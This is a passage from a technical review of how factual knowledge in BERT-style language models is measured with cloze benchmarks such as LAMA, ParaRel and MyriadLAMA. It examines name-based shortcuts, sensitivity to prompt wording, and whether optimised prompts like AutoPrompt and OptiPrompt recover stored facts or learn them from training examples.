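The filter works as intended for native languages, where BERT-base loses 26 points and E-BERT only 4. For birthplaces in T-REx, however, BERT-base loses about 11 points and E-BERT loses 6, over half as much, even though E-BERT usually isn't given the name. The deleted birthplace questions therefore seem to be easier for other reasons. BERT-base may well predict cities like Paris and Tokyo for many names, in which case the filter would disproportionately delete questions about people born in large, frequently mentioned cities. A small part of E-BERT's drop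 could still come from names, because it uses the name for the 6% of LAMA questions whose subject has no vector.

The filter also depends on BERT-base's associations. This makes sense for testing BERT-base, which can only use cues it has learned, but other models may have learned different ones. On questions about the language a person used, BERT-large loses 12 points and BERT-base loses 27. BERT-large may rely less on names, or the filter may match its associations less well. RoBERTa's similar overall drop suggests that the two model families share many cues, though copying from the subject's name probably explains much of the drop.

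The filter also misses cues in titles, because it checks only people's names. A French title can reveal a film's language just as a French first name can reveal an actor's. BERT-base still scores 43.5% on the original language of films and television programmes after filtering, and some of the correct answers are probably guesses from titles.

Saynova and colleagues measured such misses in their test of GPT-2 XL with invented subjects. Their filters included both of Poerner and colleagues' ideas and a check for answers suggested by the template. They found 8,352 predictions that fitted a known shortcut and another 1,771 confident predictions that none of the filters caught. GPT-2 XL linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec. More than half of the 1,771 predictions were about invented cities, whose names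 the person filter doesn't cover.

The LAMA-UHN score can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what BERT recalls. It is still much better evidence than the full LAMA score, especially for native languages, where the check with E-BERT supports it.

### Names are evidence

A name does contain information about a person. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) trained several models to choose among 99 nationalities given only a full name. Always giving the same answer would be right about 1% of the time. A simple classifier using sequences of one to four letters was right 48% of the time, and the correct nationality was among its top three 64% of the time. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model, was right 45% of the time after training on the same data.

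A model with no other information should therefore use the name. Poerner and colleagues call name-based reasoning a useful ability, but they object to counting it as factual knowledge.

Inoshita also reports that GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 76% right without any training on the task. Inoshita attributes its lead to world knowledge, such as the fact that "-ovich" is a typical Slavic ending. This result is harder to interpret because the model's training data may have included text about some of these people, so part of the 76% could be recall.

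Name associations can also come from what a model has learned about particular people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses such associations in a different method that is also called LAMA. A language model lists famous people who share the name, such as the politician Kakuei Tanaka for "Tanaka", and their nationalities determine the answer. Older models make similar connections without being instructed to. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a 71% probability of following "Donald", and still 34% when the prompt introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

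The second filter can't distinguish a guess based on a name from something BERT-base learned about the person, and better prompts wouldn't solve this. BERT-base ranked Italian first for both "Fulvio" and "Tomizza", so the filter deleted the fact that the writer Fulvio Tomizza used Italian. BERT-base may have predicted Italian for "Tomizza" because the surname looks Italian, or because its training text mentioned Fulvio Tomizza. In the second case, the filter removed the fact because BERT-base had learned something about its subject.

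Saynova and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by combining several signs of recall. They accepted a correct answer only if it recurred across at least five wordings, triggered none of the filters and concerned a subject with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in a year. In GPT-2 XL, 191 LAMA facts met these criteria, compared with 601 in the larger Llama 2 13B. The criteria deliberately favour clear cases over complete coverage, so these counts don't estimate how much the models know. Saynova and colleagues note that the procedure could be adapted to models like BERT. Using it with invented names would show directly how often BERT gives a confident answer about someone it cannot have read about.

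## How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

Replacing "plays in [MASK] position" with "plays at [MASK] position" raised BERT's accuracy on athletes' playing positions by 23 percentage points. In a test with several wordings for each relation, BERT-base got 63% of the facts right with at least one wording but only 27% with every wording. For the 36% it got right with only some wordings, BERT may have stored the fact but need certain phrases to produce it, or its guesses may just change with the wording.

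### Searching for better templates

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that BERT may have learned a fact from a sentence quite unlike LAMA's single template for the relation. They generated alternatives automatically and released them as LPAQA, the "LM Prompt And Query Archive". They used two methods:

- **Mining:** A program finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turns the words between them into a template. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]". In "The capital of France is Paris", the important word comes before both names, so the program also analyses the grammar and extracts "capital of [X] is [Y]".
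- **Paraphrasing:** A translation system produces seven German versions of a template and translates each back into English in seven ways. The program keeps the most probable results. "[X] shares a border with [Y]" might become "[X] adjoins [Y]".

Mining gives more variety but also useless templates such as "[X], [Y]". To find the good ones, Jiang and colleagues tried each template on a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, none of which were in the test. They either kept the most accurate template or combined the predictions of many:

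$$\text{score}(o \mid s, r) = \sum_{i} w_{r,i} \, \log P(o \mid t_{r,i}(s))$$

Here $t_{r,i}(s)$ is the prompt made from the *i*-th template for relation *r*, and the weights $w_{r,i}$ for each relation sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct objects in the separate facts more probable. The formula adds log probabilities, so a heavily weighted template can rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability.

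The table shows P@1 on T-REx in percent, using the best of four mixtures of mined, paraphrased and hand-written templates in each case. In the last row, a fact counts as correct if any template in the mixture produced the right answer.

| Templates | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's hand-written template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
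| Any template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

BERT-large led BERT-base by 1.2 points with LAMA's templates but by 5.3 with the best single templates, so the original study probably understated the benefit of the larger model.

Some of the changes that helped most were small:

| Relation | Original wording | New wording | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | is affiliated with the [Y] religion | who converted to [Y] | 60.0 |
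| Playing position | plays in [Y] position | plays at [Y] position | 23.2 |
| Subclass of | is a subclass of [Y] | is a type of [Y] | 22.7 |
| Record label | is represented by music label [Y] | recorded for [Y] | 17.2 |
| Country of origin | was created in [Y] | was made in [Y] | 10.8 |
| Country of origin | was created in [Y] | is created in [Y] | 10.0 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that LAMA's scores were a rather weak lower bound on BERT's knowledge. The prompt weights also worked well across models. BERT-base scored 40.1% with weights trained on BERT-large, slightly more than with its own. The combined prompts clearly beat the hand-written templates on LAMA-UHN, so the improvement doesn't come only from names that give away the answer.

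But some of the improvement may come from better guessing. A mined template doesn't have to mean the same as the original. The one about converting to a religion, for example, doesn't fit most religious people, because they never converted. The combination for religion also gave 19% of the weight to "[Y] tirthankara [X]". A tirthankara is a Jain spiritual teacher, so this template practically contains one of the possible answers.

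Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that "French" counted no more than any other language. By this measure, the best combination of prompts raised BERT-base's score by only 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 8.5 points on the usual measure. Much of the usual gain therefore came from facts with common answers. Youssef and colleagues describe later methods that use gradients to train prompts, which makes it even harder to tell whether a correct answer was recovered from the model or learned while training the prompt.

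### Does BERT give the same answer twice?

A model can give the same answer however a prompt is worded and still be wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to measure consistency and accuracy separately. ParaRel has 328 templates covering 38 of LAMA's 41 relations, with between 2 and 20 templates per relation.

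They started with LAMA's templates and added the correct paraphrases from LPAQA, phrases from Wikipedia and some of their own. Two more experts then checked every template. Graduate students judged a sample and agreed that 95.5% of the supposed paraphrases were correct.

Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that draw the same answer. For a relation *r* with *n* templates, it is:

$$\text{Consistency}_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_k(s) = \hat{y}_l(s)\big]$$

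Here $\hat{y}_k(s)$ is the model's first choice when template *k* contains subject *s*. Suppose the model answers "Paris" for three of five wordings and "London" for the other two. Five wordings make ten pairs. Both answers are "Paris" in three pairs and "London" in one, so the consistency is 4/10, or 0.4. If four of the five answers were "Paris", it would be 0.6. Consistency does not depend on which answer is correct.

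Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has only one correct object. They also limited the model's choices to objects that occur in the relation, which makes both agreement and correct answers more likely. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) introduced ParaRel*, a revised version of the benchmark, and kept both restrictions.

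The table gives results in percent. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that saves memory by sharing parameters between layers.

| Model | Consistency | Right with at least one wording | Right with LAMA's wording | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 100.0 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 58.5 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 61.1 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 52.1 | 56.2 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
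| RoBERTa-large | 56.3 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 52.1 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 23.8 |

BERT-base beats the majority baseline by almost 23 points with LAMA's wording, but by only 4 when it has to answer correctly with every wording. The stricter test is harsh for a relation with 20 templates, because the model can fail on a fact due to one awkward sentence.

The majority baseline is perfectly consistent because it ignores the subject. A weak model can be fairly consistent for similar reasons. Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. The one trained on a million tokens had a consistency of 37.1%, compared with 31.5% for one trained on 100 million. The first model was also much smaller and only half as accurate.

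BERT-large's consistency ranges from 92% on "capital of" to 44% on "owned by". For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar, perhaps because the second phrase often describes plants and animals. Given three wordings of a prompt about who developed or created iCloud, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony.

Even minor edits to a prompt changed some answers. When two templates had the same vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave the same answer to both 78.7% of the time. When only the grammatical structure differed, it did so 67.5% of the time.

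### Training BERT to be consistent

Elazar and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with further training. They gave BERT-base several wordings of the same fact and penalised differences between the resulting probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{k<l} \big[ D_{KL}(Q_k \,\|\, Q_l) + D_{KL}(Q_l \,\|\, Q_k) \big] + \mathcal{L}_{MLM}$$

$Q_k$ is the probability distribution over the relation's possible objects for wording *k*, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The last term is BERT's usual fill-in-the-blank objective, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the $D_{KL}$ term.

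They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Consistency | Right with LAMA's wording | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 58.2 | 45.6 | 27.3 |
| Full training | 64.0 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency penalty | 60.9 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| Without the fill-in-the-blank objective | 80.8 | 16.9 | 9.1 |

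Training BERT to treat paraphrases alike raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, and 1.3 of those came without the consistency penalty. This gives little support to the idea that BERT stores many facts it cannot retrieve with LAMA's wording, although training on three relations may not have been enough to make them retrievable. The last row shows that a model can become much more consistent while losing most of its correct answers.

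Youssef and colleagues describe alternatives that leave the tested model's own parameters unchanged. One trains a second copy of the model to rewrite prompts, and another adds small networks, called adapters, to make the model less sensitive to phrasing.

### A hundred templates per relation

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, went much further with MyriadLAMA, which has 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five templates for each relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and removed poor results by hand. They also varied the subject's name with aliases from Wikidata. Each subject-relation pair has 263 prompts on average.

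The facts come mostly from LAMA-UHN. Zhao and colleagues added other valid objects and accepted alternative names, such as both "UK" and "Britain". BERT-base's results were:

| Prompts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | 11.0% |
| LAMA's template | 24.0% |
| Best template per relation, with the best alias for each subject | 42.5% |
| Any prompt | 62.1% |

Zhao and colleagues take the last figure as a rough upper limit on how many facts a model contains, and conclude that even the best single template misses many of them. But a model can also score high on this measure by guessing differently from one template to another. If some templates led BERT to answer "French" for everyone and others led it to answer "Italian", it would get credit for every native speaker of French or Italian in the test.

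A template can make some answers more likely regardless of the subject. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, the probability of "science" as the answer for the "instance of" relation averaged 8% across templates but reached 53% for the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

BERT-base failed on 38% of the facts with every available prompt, even though each additional prompt gave it another chance to guess correctly. It probably hasn't stored most of these facts in any form that a fill-in-the-blank sentence could retrieve.

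BERT-base's consistency was 16.8% on MyriadLAMA and 58.5% on ParaRel, but the two figures aren't comparable because Zhao and colleagues didn't limit MyriadLAMA's answers to a relation's objects. MyriadLAMA's templates also vary more than ParaRel's. One template for playing position is "[X] is a famous [Y] player", where "football" would be a natural answer, but the test expects a position such as "goalkeeper".

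Changing the template reduced consistency much more than changing the subject's name. Consistency was 57.5% when only the subject's alias changed and 15.0% when only the template changed. It was 29.0% among the 20 templates derived from the same hand-written sentence and 10.7% between templates from different sentences. A test made of close paraphrases will therefore make BERT look more consistent than one with more varied wording.

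Zhao also rated samples of templates from the collections without knowing their source. About 98% of the templates from MyriadLAMA and from ParaRel expressed the relation for at least some facts, but only about 40% of those from LPAQA did. LPAQA's "any template" score can therefore count right words produced by templates that don't express the relation.

### When "capital" becomes "governmental seat"

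Wiland and colleagues found an especially large effect of wording in BEAR, which has three templates per relation. When they changed sentences like "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" to "Uganda has its governmental seat in Kampala", BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80%. Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop. The much larger Llama 2 models, which predict the next word, showed no such drop.

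Wiland and colleagues suggest that BERT's training text, mainly Wikipedia, contained too few styles of writing. This is hard to reconcile with the ParaRel results, in which RoBERTa was less consistent than BERT despite being trained on more varied text. Elazar and colleagues suggest that concentrating on Wikipedia helped BERT. The comparison with Llama 2 can't show which suggestion is right, because even the smallest Llama 2 model has over 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

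Overall scores can hide such failures. BERT-base averaged 18.4% on BEAR, and its score varied by only 0.4 points between templates because gains in some relations offset losses in others.

### Missing facts or unfamiliar phrasing?

Capitals are the best evidence that BERT can store a fact and fail to produce it, because clues in names and a bias toward common answers can't explain most of its success with them. If BERT fills in the right city after "capital" but not after "governmental seat", the failure doesn't show that the fact is missing.

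This also helps explain why BERT-large was 92% consistent on "capital of" in ParaRel. Elazar and colleagues print three wordings for this relation, all of which keep the familiar word "capital": "The capital of [X] is [Y]", "[X]'s capital, [Y]" and "[X]'s capital city, [Y]".

BERT may still have stored something closer to a remembered sentence than to a fact. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) found evidence that models memorise sentences from their training text and repeat the object. A model that does this would probably fail on a paraphrase. They also found evidence of two other shortcuts in the 32 models they studied. They estimated these effects from existing data, without retraining models on altered text.

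For birthplaces, owners and other relations with many plausible answers, unstable guessing is often the simpler explanation. One correct answer about Adriaan Pauw's origins is weak evidence of knowledge when two other wordings produce Madagascar and Luxembourg. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) argues that a next-word model "may possess the relevant factual knowledge" if it answers the original question correctly but fails on a paraphrase, though the correct answer there could also have been a guess.

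Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). The gap is notable because a model that changes its answers has more chances to get one right. It fits the idea that BERT has some stable knowledge, but guesses based on names can also be stable.

### Newer models

Models other than BERT are also sensitive to wording. Kissling and colleagues extended BEAR to five wordings per relation and found that confidence estimates matched accuracy better when they accounted for disagreement between wordings. This held for ModernBERT too, which suggests that its answers also vary with the wording. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that multilingual models are considerably less consistent outside English.

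Zhao and colleagues found that next-word models did much better when the prompt included solved examples. Llama 3 8B averaged 34% on MyriadLAMA with only an instruction and 73% with four examples that used the same template. With the examples, its best template for each relation scored less than 5 points above the average, compared with 37 points without them. Some of the gain came from learning the format, since only 16% of its answers without examples were single words.

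Larger and newer models are still sensitive to wording in other tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell by 12% to 13% in models with one to eight billion parameters. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

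## Do optimised prompts recover facts or learn them?

Optimised prompts both recover facts and learn them. A program searches for these prompts or trains them on example facts so that they yield more correct answers. The best-known method raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 48.6%. But about two thirds of the net gain came from facts that a simple classifier or a randomised copy of BERT could also predict after training on the same examples. The rest of the gain is reasonable evidence that LAMA's templates missed facts BERT had stored, but BERT may store fewer facts than the higher score suggests.

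### AutoPrompt: searching for words

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let a program write the prompt. For each relation, it builds a template from the subject, five or seven "trigger tokens" and the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every subject. The search works like this:

1. Put [MASK] in every trigger position.
2. Pick one position and estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much putting it there would raise the probability of the correct answers. Keep the *k* most promising tokens.
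3. Run BERT with each of these candidates on a new batch of facts and keep the best one.
4. Repeat many times, then choose the prompt that did best on facts set aside for this purpose.

The estimate in step 2 uses the gradient, which shows how the log-probability of the correct object *o* would change with small changes to the input vector at that position:

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k} \; \big[ e(w)^{\top} \, \nabla \log P(o \mid t_r(s)) \big]$$

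Here $e(w)$ is BERT's input vector for token *w*. The estimate is rough, but it avoids running BERT once for each of the 30,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary.

Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts per relation from the T-REx collection and Wikidata, none of them in the LAMA test. They also excluded proper nouns and all answers in the training facts from the trigger tokens, so that the program couldn't raise its score by writing common answers into the prompt.

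The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish, such as "[X] is memory arcade branding by [MASK]" for a product's developer. BERT-base still scored 42.9% on T-REx with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". But they noted that when the training facts are unbalanced, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

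### OptiPrompt: training the input vectors

BERT converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before doing anything else with it. Zhong and colleagues saw no reason why the vectors in a prompt should correspond to real words. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts trainable vectors where AutoPrompt has trigger tokens:

$$t_r = [X]\,[V]_1\,[V]_2 \ldots [V]_m\,[\text{MASK}]$$

Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to minimise the average negative log-probability of the correct objects, while all of BERT's own parameters stay fixed:

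$$\text{loss}(r) = \frac{1}{|T_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in T_r} -\log P\big(o \mid t_r(s)\big)$$

Here $T_r$ is the set of training facts for relation *r*. OptiPrompt used the same facts as AutoPrompt, with 800 per relation for training and 200 for development. The most accurate version starts from the vectors of the words in LAMA's template, such as "is" and "citizen", and keeps the blank in the same place.

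The table shows P@1 for BERT-base in percent. LAMA-UHN is the subset without helpful names.

| Prompts | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All of T-REx | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| LAMA's manual templates | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA, best single template | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
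| OptiPrompt, from manual templates | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

AutoPrompt's 42.2% is slightly below the published figure, probably because Zhong and colleagues used a different list of candidate answers.

Manual templates still do better than optimised prompts on the two one-to-one relations, both about capitals. On "capital of", BERT-base scores 73.8% with the manual template and 56.7% with OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that the search rarely finds them. Accuracy on birthplaces doesn't improve either, at 21.1% with the manual template and 20.6% with OptiPrompt. By contrast, accuracy rises from 0.6% to 76.5% on religion and from 0.8% to 63.6% on musical genre. In both relations, a single answer is correct for more than half of the test questions.

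In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) got similar scores with a different method. They trained weighted mixtures of such "soft prompts" and reached 50.7% with BERT-base, or 48.1% when they started from random vectors, which scored 0.7% before training. They took this as proof that earlier work had underestimated how much language models know.

Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, kept LAMA's templates and fine-tuned all of BERT-base on AutoPrompt's facts. The fine-tuned model scored 48.4% on T-REx and 39.1% on LAMA-UHN, almost the same as OptiPrompt. They suggest that BERT already had the knowledge and that the extra training only adapts it to short factual sentences. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, so a prompt that achieves the same score may have learned some facts in training too.

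### Predicting facts from other facts

None of the training facts were in the test, so the prompts can't have memorised test answers. Researchers had assumed that this was enough to show that the prompts recover facts rather than learn them, since learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with two programs that involve no language model. One always gives the most common answer in the training facts for a relation. The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines how common an answer is with how often each word or word piece in the subject's name goes with that answer:

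$$P(o \mid s, r) \propto P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{|s|} P(w_i \mid o, r)$$

Here $w_1, \ldots, w_{|s|}$ are the tokens of the subject's name. The classifier ignores their order and adds one to every count, so that a combination absent from the training data doesn't get a probability of zero. The table gives accuracy on LAMA in percent.

| Relations | Most common training answer | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
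| All 41 | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| One-to-one | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Many-to-one | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| Many-to-many | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| Manufacturer | 8.9 | 62.0 |
| Member of | 2.2 | 59.6 |

Naive Bayes beats the majority baseline of 22.0%, even though that baseline is based on the test answers. It is useless for capitals, but it learns that products with "BMW" in their name are made by BMW, and that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, is probably a member of FIFA.

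### What prompts get out of a random model

The classifier shows that the training facts contain usable patterns, but not that a prompt can learn them. Researchers who study grammar in language models had already faced a similar problem. They train a small classifier, or probe, to predict something like parts of speech from a model's internal vectors, and a good score can reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed also training the probe on random labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the resulting measure, selectivity, as the score on the real task minus the score on the random one.

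Zhong and colleagues adapted the idea by randomising the model and leaving the answers alone, which preserves the patterns linking names to answers. They used two versions of BERT-base:

- With random embeddings, the input vectors of all tokens are random, and so is the output layer, which shares them. The layers in between keep what they learned in training.
- In the fully random model, every parameter is random, so the model has learned nothing from any text.

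They searched for prompts on both models. They also fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on the same facts, to estimate how much a network of this kind could learn from them. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over the 41 relations.

| Method | Random embeddings | Fully random model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.8 | 21.0 |

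With OptiPrompt, an untrained network gets one in six T-REx facts right. Nearly all of these correct answers are the most common answer in the training facts. With random embeddings, the most common answer accounts for about 16 of the 20.3 points, and the rest come from more specific patterns. For example, when asked which jurisdiction a law or office belongs to, OptiPrompt scores 42.8%, and the most common answer accounts for only 8 of those points.

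BERT may well have stored some facts that are also easy to predict. Subtracting 20.3 from 48.6 would remove those facts too, so it would be wrong to call the remainder knowledge.

The controls can also be too lenient, because a trained model gives a prompt more to work with than a random one. AutoPrompt gets nothing out of the fully random model. Yet with the real BERT-base, it found prompts for six relations that produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The clearest case is its prompt for the position a person held:

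"[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]."

With this prompt, BERT-base answers "bishop" for every person in the test. It scores 27.2%, far above the manual template's 8.0%, but only because "bishop" is the correct answer for 27.2% of the people. The ban on using answers as trigger tokens didn't prevent this, since "consecrated" leads the model to "bishop" just as effectively as the word itself would.

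Milder forms of optimisation can have the same effect. LPAQA's template for this relation only adds the word "a" to LAMA's, giving "has the position of a [MASK]". This raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found more direct evidence that tests on random models understate what a prompt can learn. They trained prompts to make GPT-2, a next-word model, label parts of speech. The prompts scored 13.1% on a randomised GPT-2, barely above the 12.6% for always giving the most common label, so by that test they learned very little by themselves. But when they gave every distinct word a random label instead, the prompts scored 74.5% on the trained GPT-2 and 7.7% on the randomised one. GPT-2 can't have contained the random labels beforehand, so the prompts must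 have learned them with the help of its trained representations. These prompts had 200 trainable vectors and over 100,000 training examples, so OptiPrompt, with a handful of vectors and 800 facts, has much less capacity to learn this way.

### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided the test. A fact counts as easy if Naive Bayes or either of the two fine-tuned random models predicts it correctly, and as hard otherwise. This gives 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. BERT-base's P@1 in percent is:

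| Prompts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's manual templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over the manual templates on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of the knowledge it seemed to uncover in 2020 was therefore predictable from the training facts. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points over the manual templates on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones.

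These averages give each relation the same weight, even "capital of", which has only one easy fact. In total, OptiPrompt gets roughly 6,200 more facts right than the manual templates, about 4,200 of them easy and 2,000 hard. Easy facts make up less than a third of the test but account for two thirds of the gain.

AutoPrompt gets 100% of the easy playing positions right and 0% of the hard ones, because its prompt almost always produces "midfielder". On musical instruments, OptiPrompt raises the easy score from 7.8% to 88.1% but lowers the hard score from 7.5% to 1.4%, because it makes the model more likely to answer "piano", which is right only for pianists.

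The gain on hard facts is more interesting, but part of it comes from repairing bad templates. On citizenship, where LAMA's template never works, OptiPrompt gets 39.0% of the hard facts right, which accounts for about 290 of the 2,000 additional hard facts. LPAQA's plain rewording, "is a citizen of", already gets 31.9%. BERT must therefore have had some information about these people's nationalities, or at least about their names, and an ordinary English sentence brings out most of it.

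### What remains of the lower bound?

Jiang and colleagues described LPAQA's higher score as a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows. A score is a lower bound only if the prompt itself contributes nothing to the answers, and a prompt that a program has fitted to 800 facts does contribute. OptiPrompt scores 16.6% on T-REx even when BERT's parameters are random and the model knows no facts, so its scores are not lower bounds.

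Testing only the hard facts doesn't restore the bound. Zhong and colleagues concede that their three models may have missed ways to predict these facts from the training facts. They also point out that the split doesn't show how BERT arrived at any particular answer. One of their examples asks where Francis Hagerup worked. BERT-base answers London with LPAQA's prompt, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's and Oslo, which is correct, with OptiPrompt's. It may have stored something about Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister. Alternatively, it may have recognised a Scandinavian name, with OptiPrompt's training leading it to answer with a capital city. Naive Bayes and a random model could make this guess only if the name's parts appeared in the training facts. Otherwise, the fact would count as hard.

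The results on LAMA-UHN partly address this worry. OptiPrompt beats the manual templates there by 16.6 points, nearly the same margin as on the full test, so names that hint at the answer can't explain most of its advantage. But LAMA-UHN doesn't control for common answers.

Three other experiments bear on how much of the gain is recall:

- Qin and Eisner split T-REx so that no answer in the training facts was also an answer in the test. Their method then raised BERT-base's score by only 4.1 points, from 18.9% to 23.0%, compared with 14.7 points on the usual split.
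- Fichtel and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning 41 times, each time leaving out all the facts of one relation and testing on that relation. The average score was about 30.5%, slightly below the 31.1% of the original BERT-base.
- Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, cut the two most common answers in each relation's training facts down to the frequency of the third. The score of P-tuning, a method similar to OptiPrompt, barely fell, from 49.4% to 48.8%. Prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors to a manual template, fell from 47.5% to 42.3%.

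Qin and Eisner's test is probably the most informative. Its 4.1-point gain may understate how much the prompt helps BERT recall facts, because a prompt trained on one set of answers tends to favour those answers, and all of them are wrong in this test. Still, the gain on the usual split is more than three times as large, and much of the difference must come from answers that appear in both the training facts and the test.

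Fichtel and colleagues' result shows that BERT needs examples of the relation itself, but those examples can teach it both which answers are common and what a vague template means. On continents, BERT-base scored 25.4% originally, 80.4% after full fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning that left continents out. Learning the usual answer could account for most of the improvement, since always answering "Antarctica" would have scored 72%, though Fichtel and colleagues think the training helped BERT understand the prompt. A few relations did improve without any examples of their own. "Subclass of" rose from 30.7% to 48.2%, which is better evidence that BERT had stored knowledge the template didn't retrieve, although related relations in the training facts may have supplied some of the answers.

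Wang and colleagues' rebalancing had a small effect, which suggests that P-tuning doesn't depend heavily on the one or two most common answers. But the remaining answers were still unevenly distributed, and P-tuning could still have learned any links between names and answers.

These results suggest that manual templates miss some of the facts BERT-base has stored, perhaps several percent of T-REx, but nobody has measured the amount precisely. Youssef and colleagues similarly write that it "remains unclear" whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model.

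### Controls for an optimised prompt

Anyone who reports a score from optimised prompts should give these figures alongside it, for each relation as well as on average:

- The accuracy of the most common training answer and of a Naive Bayes classifier, both fitted to the same facts as the prompt. These take seconds to compute and would have exposed the manufacturer relation immediately.
- The score that the same optimisation reaches with random embeddings and with a fully random model, plus the score from fine-tuning both. A low score from the prompt search alone proves little, as AutoPrompt's 0% shows.
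- How often the prompt produces the most common training answer with the real model, compared with how often that answer is correct.
- Separate scores for easy and hard facts, with a manual template as the comparison.
- The score when the training facts and the test have no answers in common.

Comparing models requires the random controls for each one, since one may be better at learning from the training examples. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison on a test restricted to answers that all their models could give. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scored 52.7% and BERT-base 50.8%, while their random versions scored 19.3% and 19.9%. BERT-large's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from learning more from the training facts, and Zhong and colleagues infer that it may store 1% or 2% more of the LAMA facts than BERT-base.

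A prompt that works on a second model still needs these checks, because a string of words that makes one model answer "bishop" for everybody could easily do the same with another. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that AutoPrompt's prompts carry over better to new models if the search uses two models at once, whereas trained vectors work only with the model they came from.

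For estimating what a model has stored, several hand-written paraphrases are safer than a trained prompt. They will miss some facts, but they haven't been fitted to hundreds of answers from the same database.

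## Does the prompt decide the answer more than the subject does?

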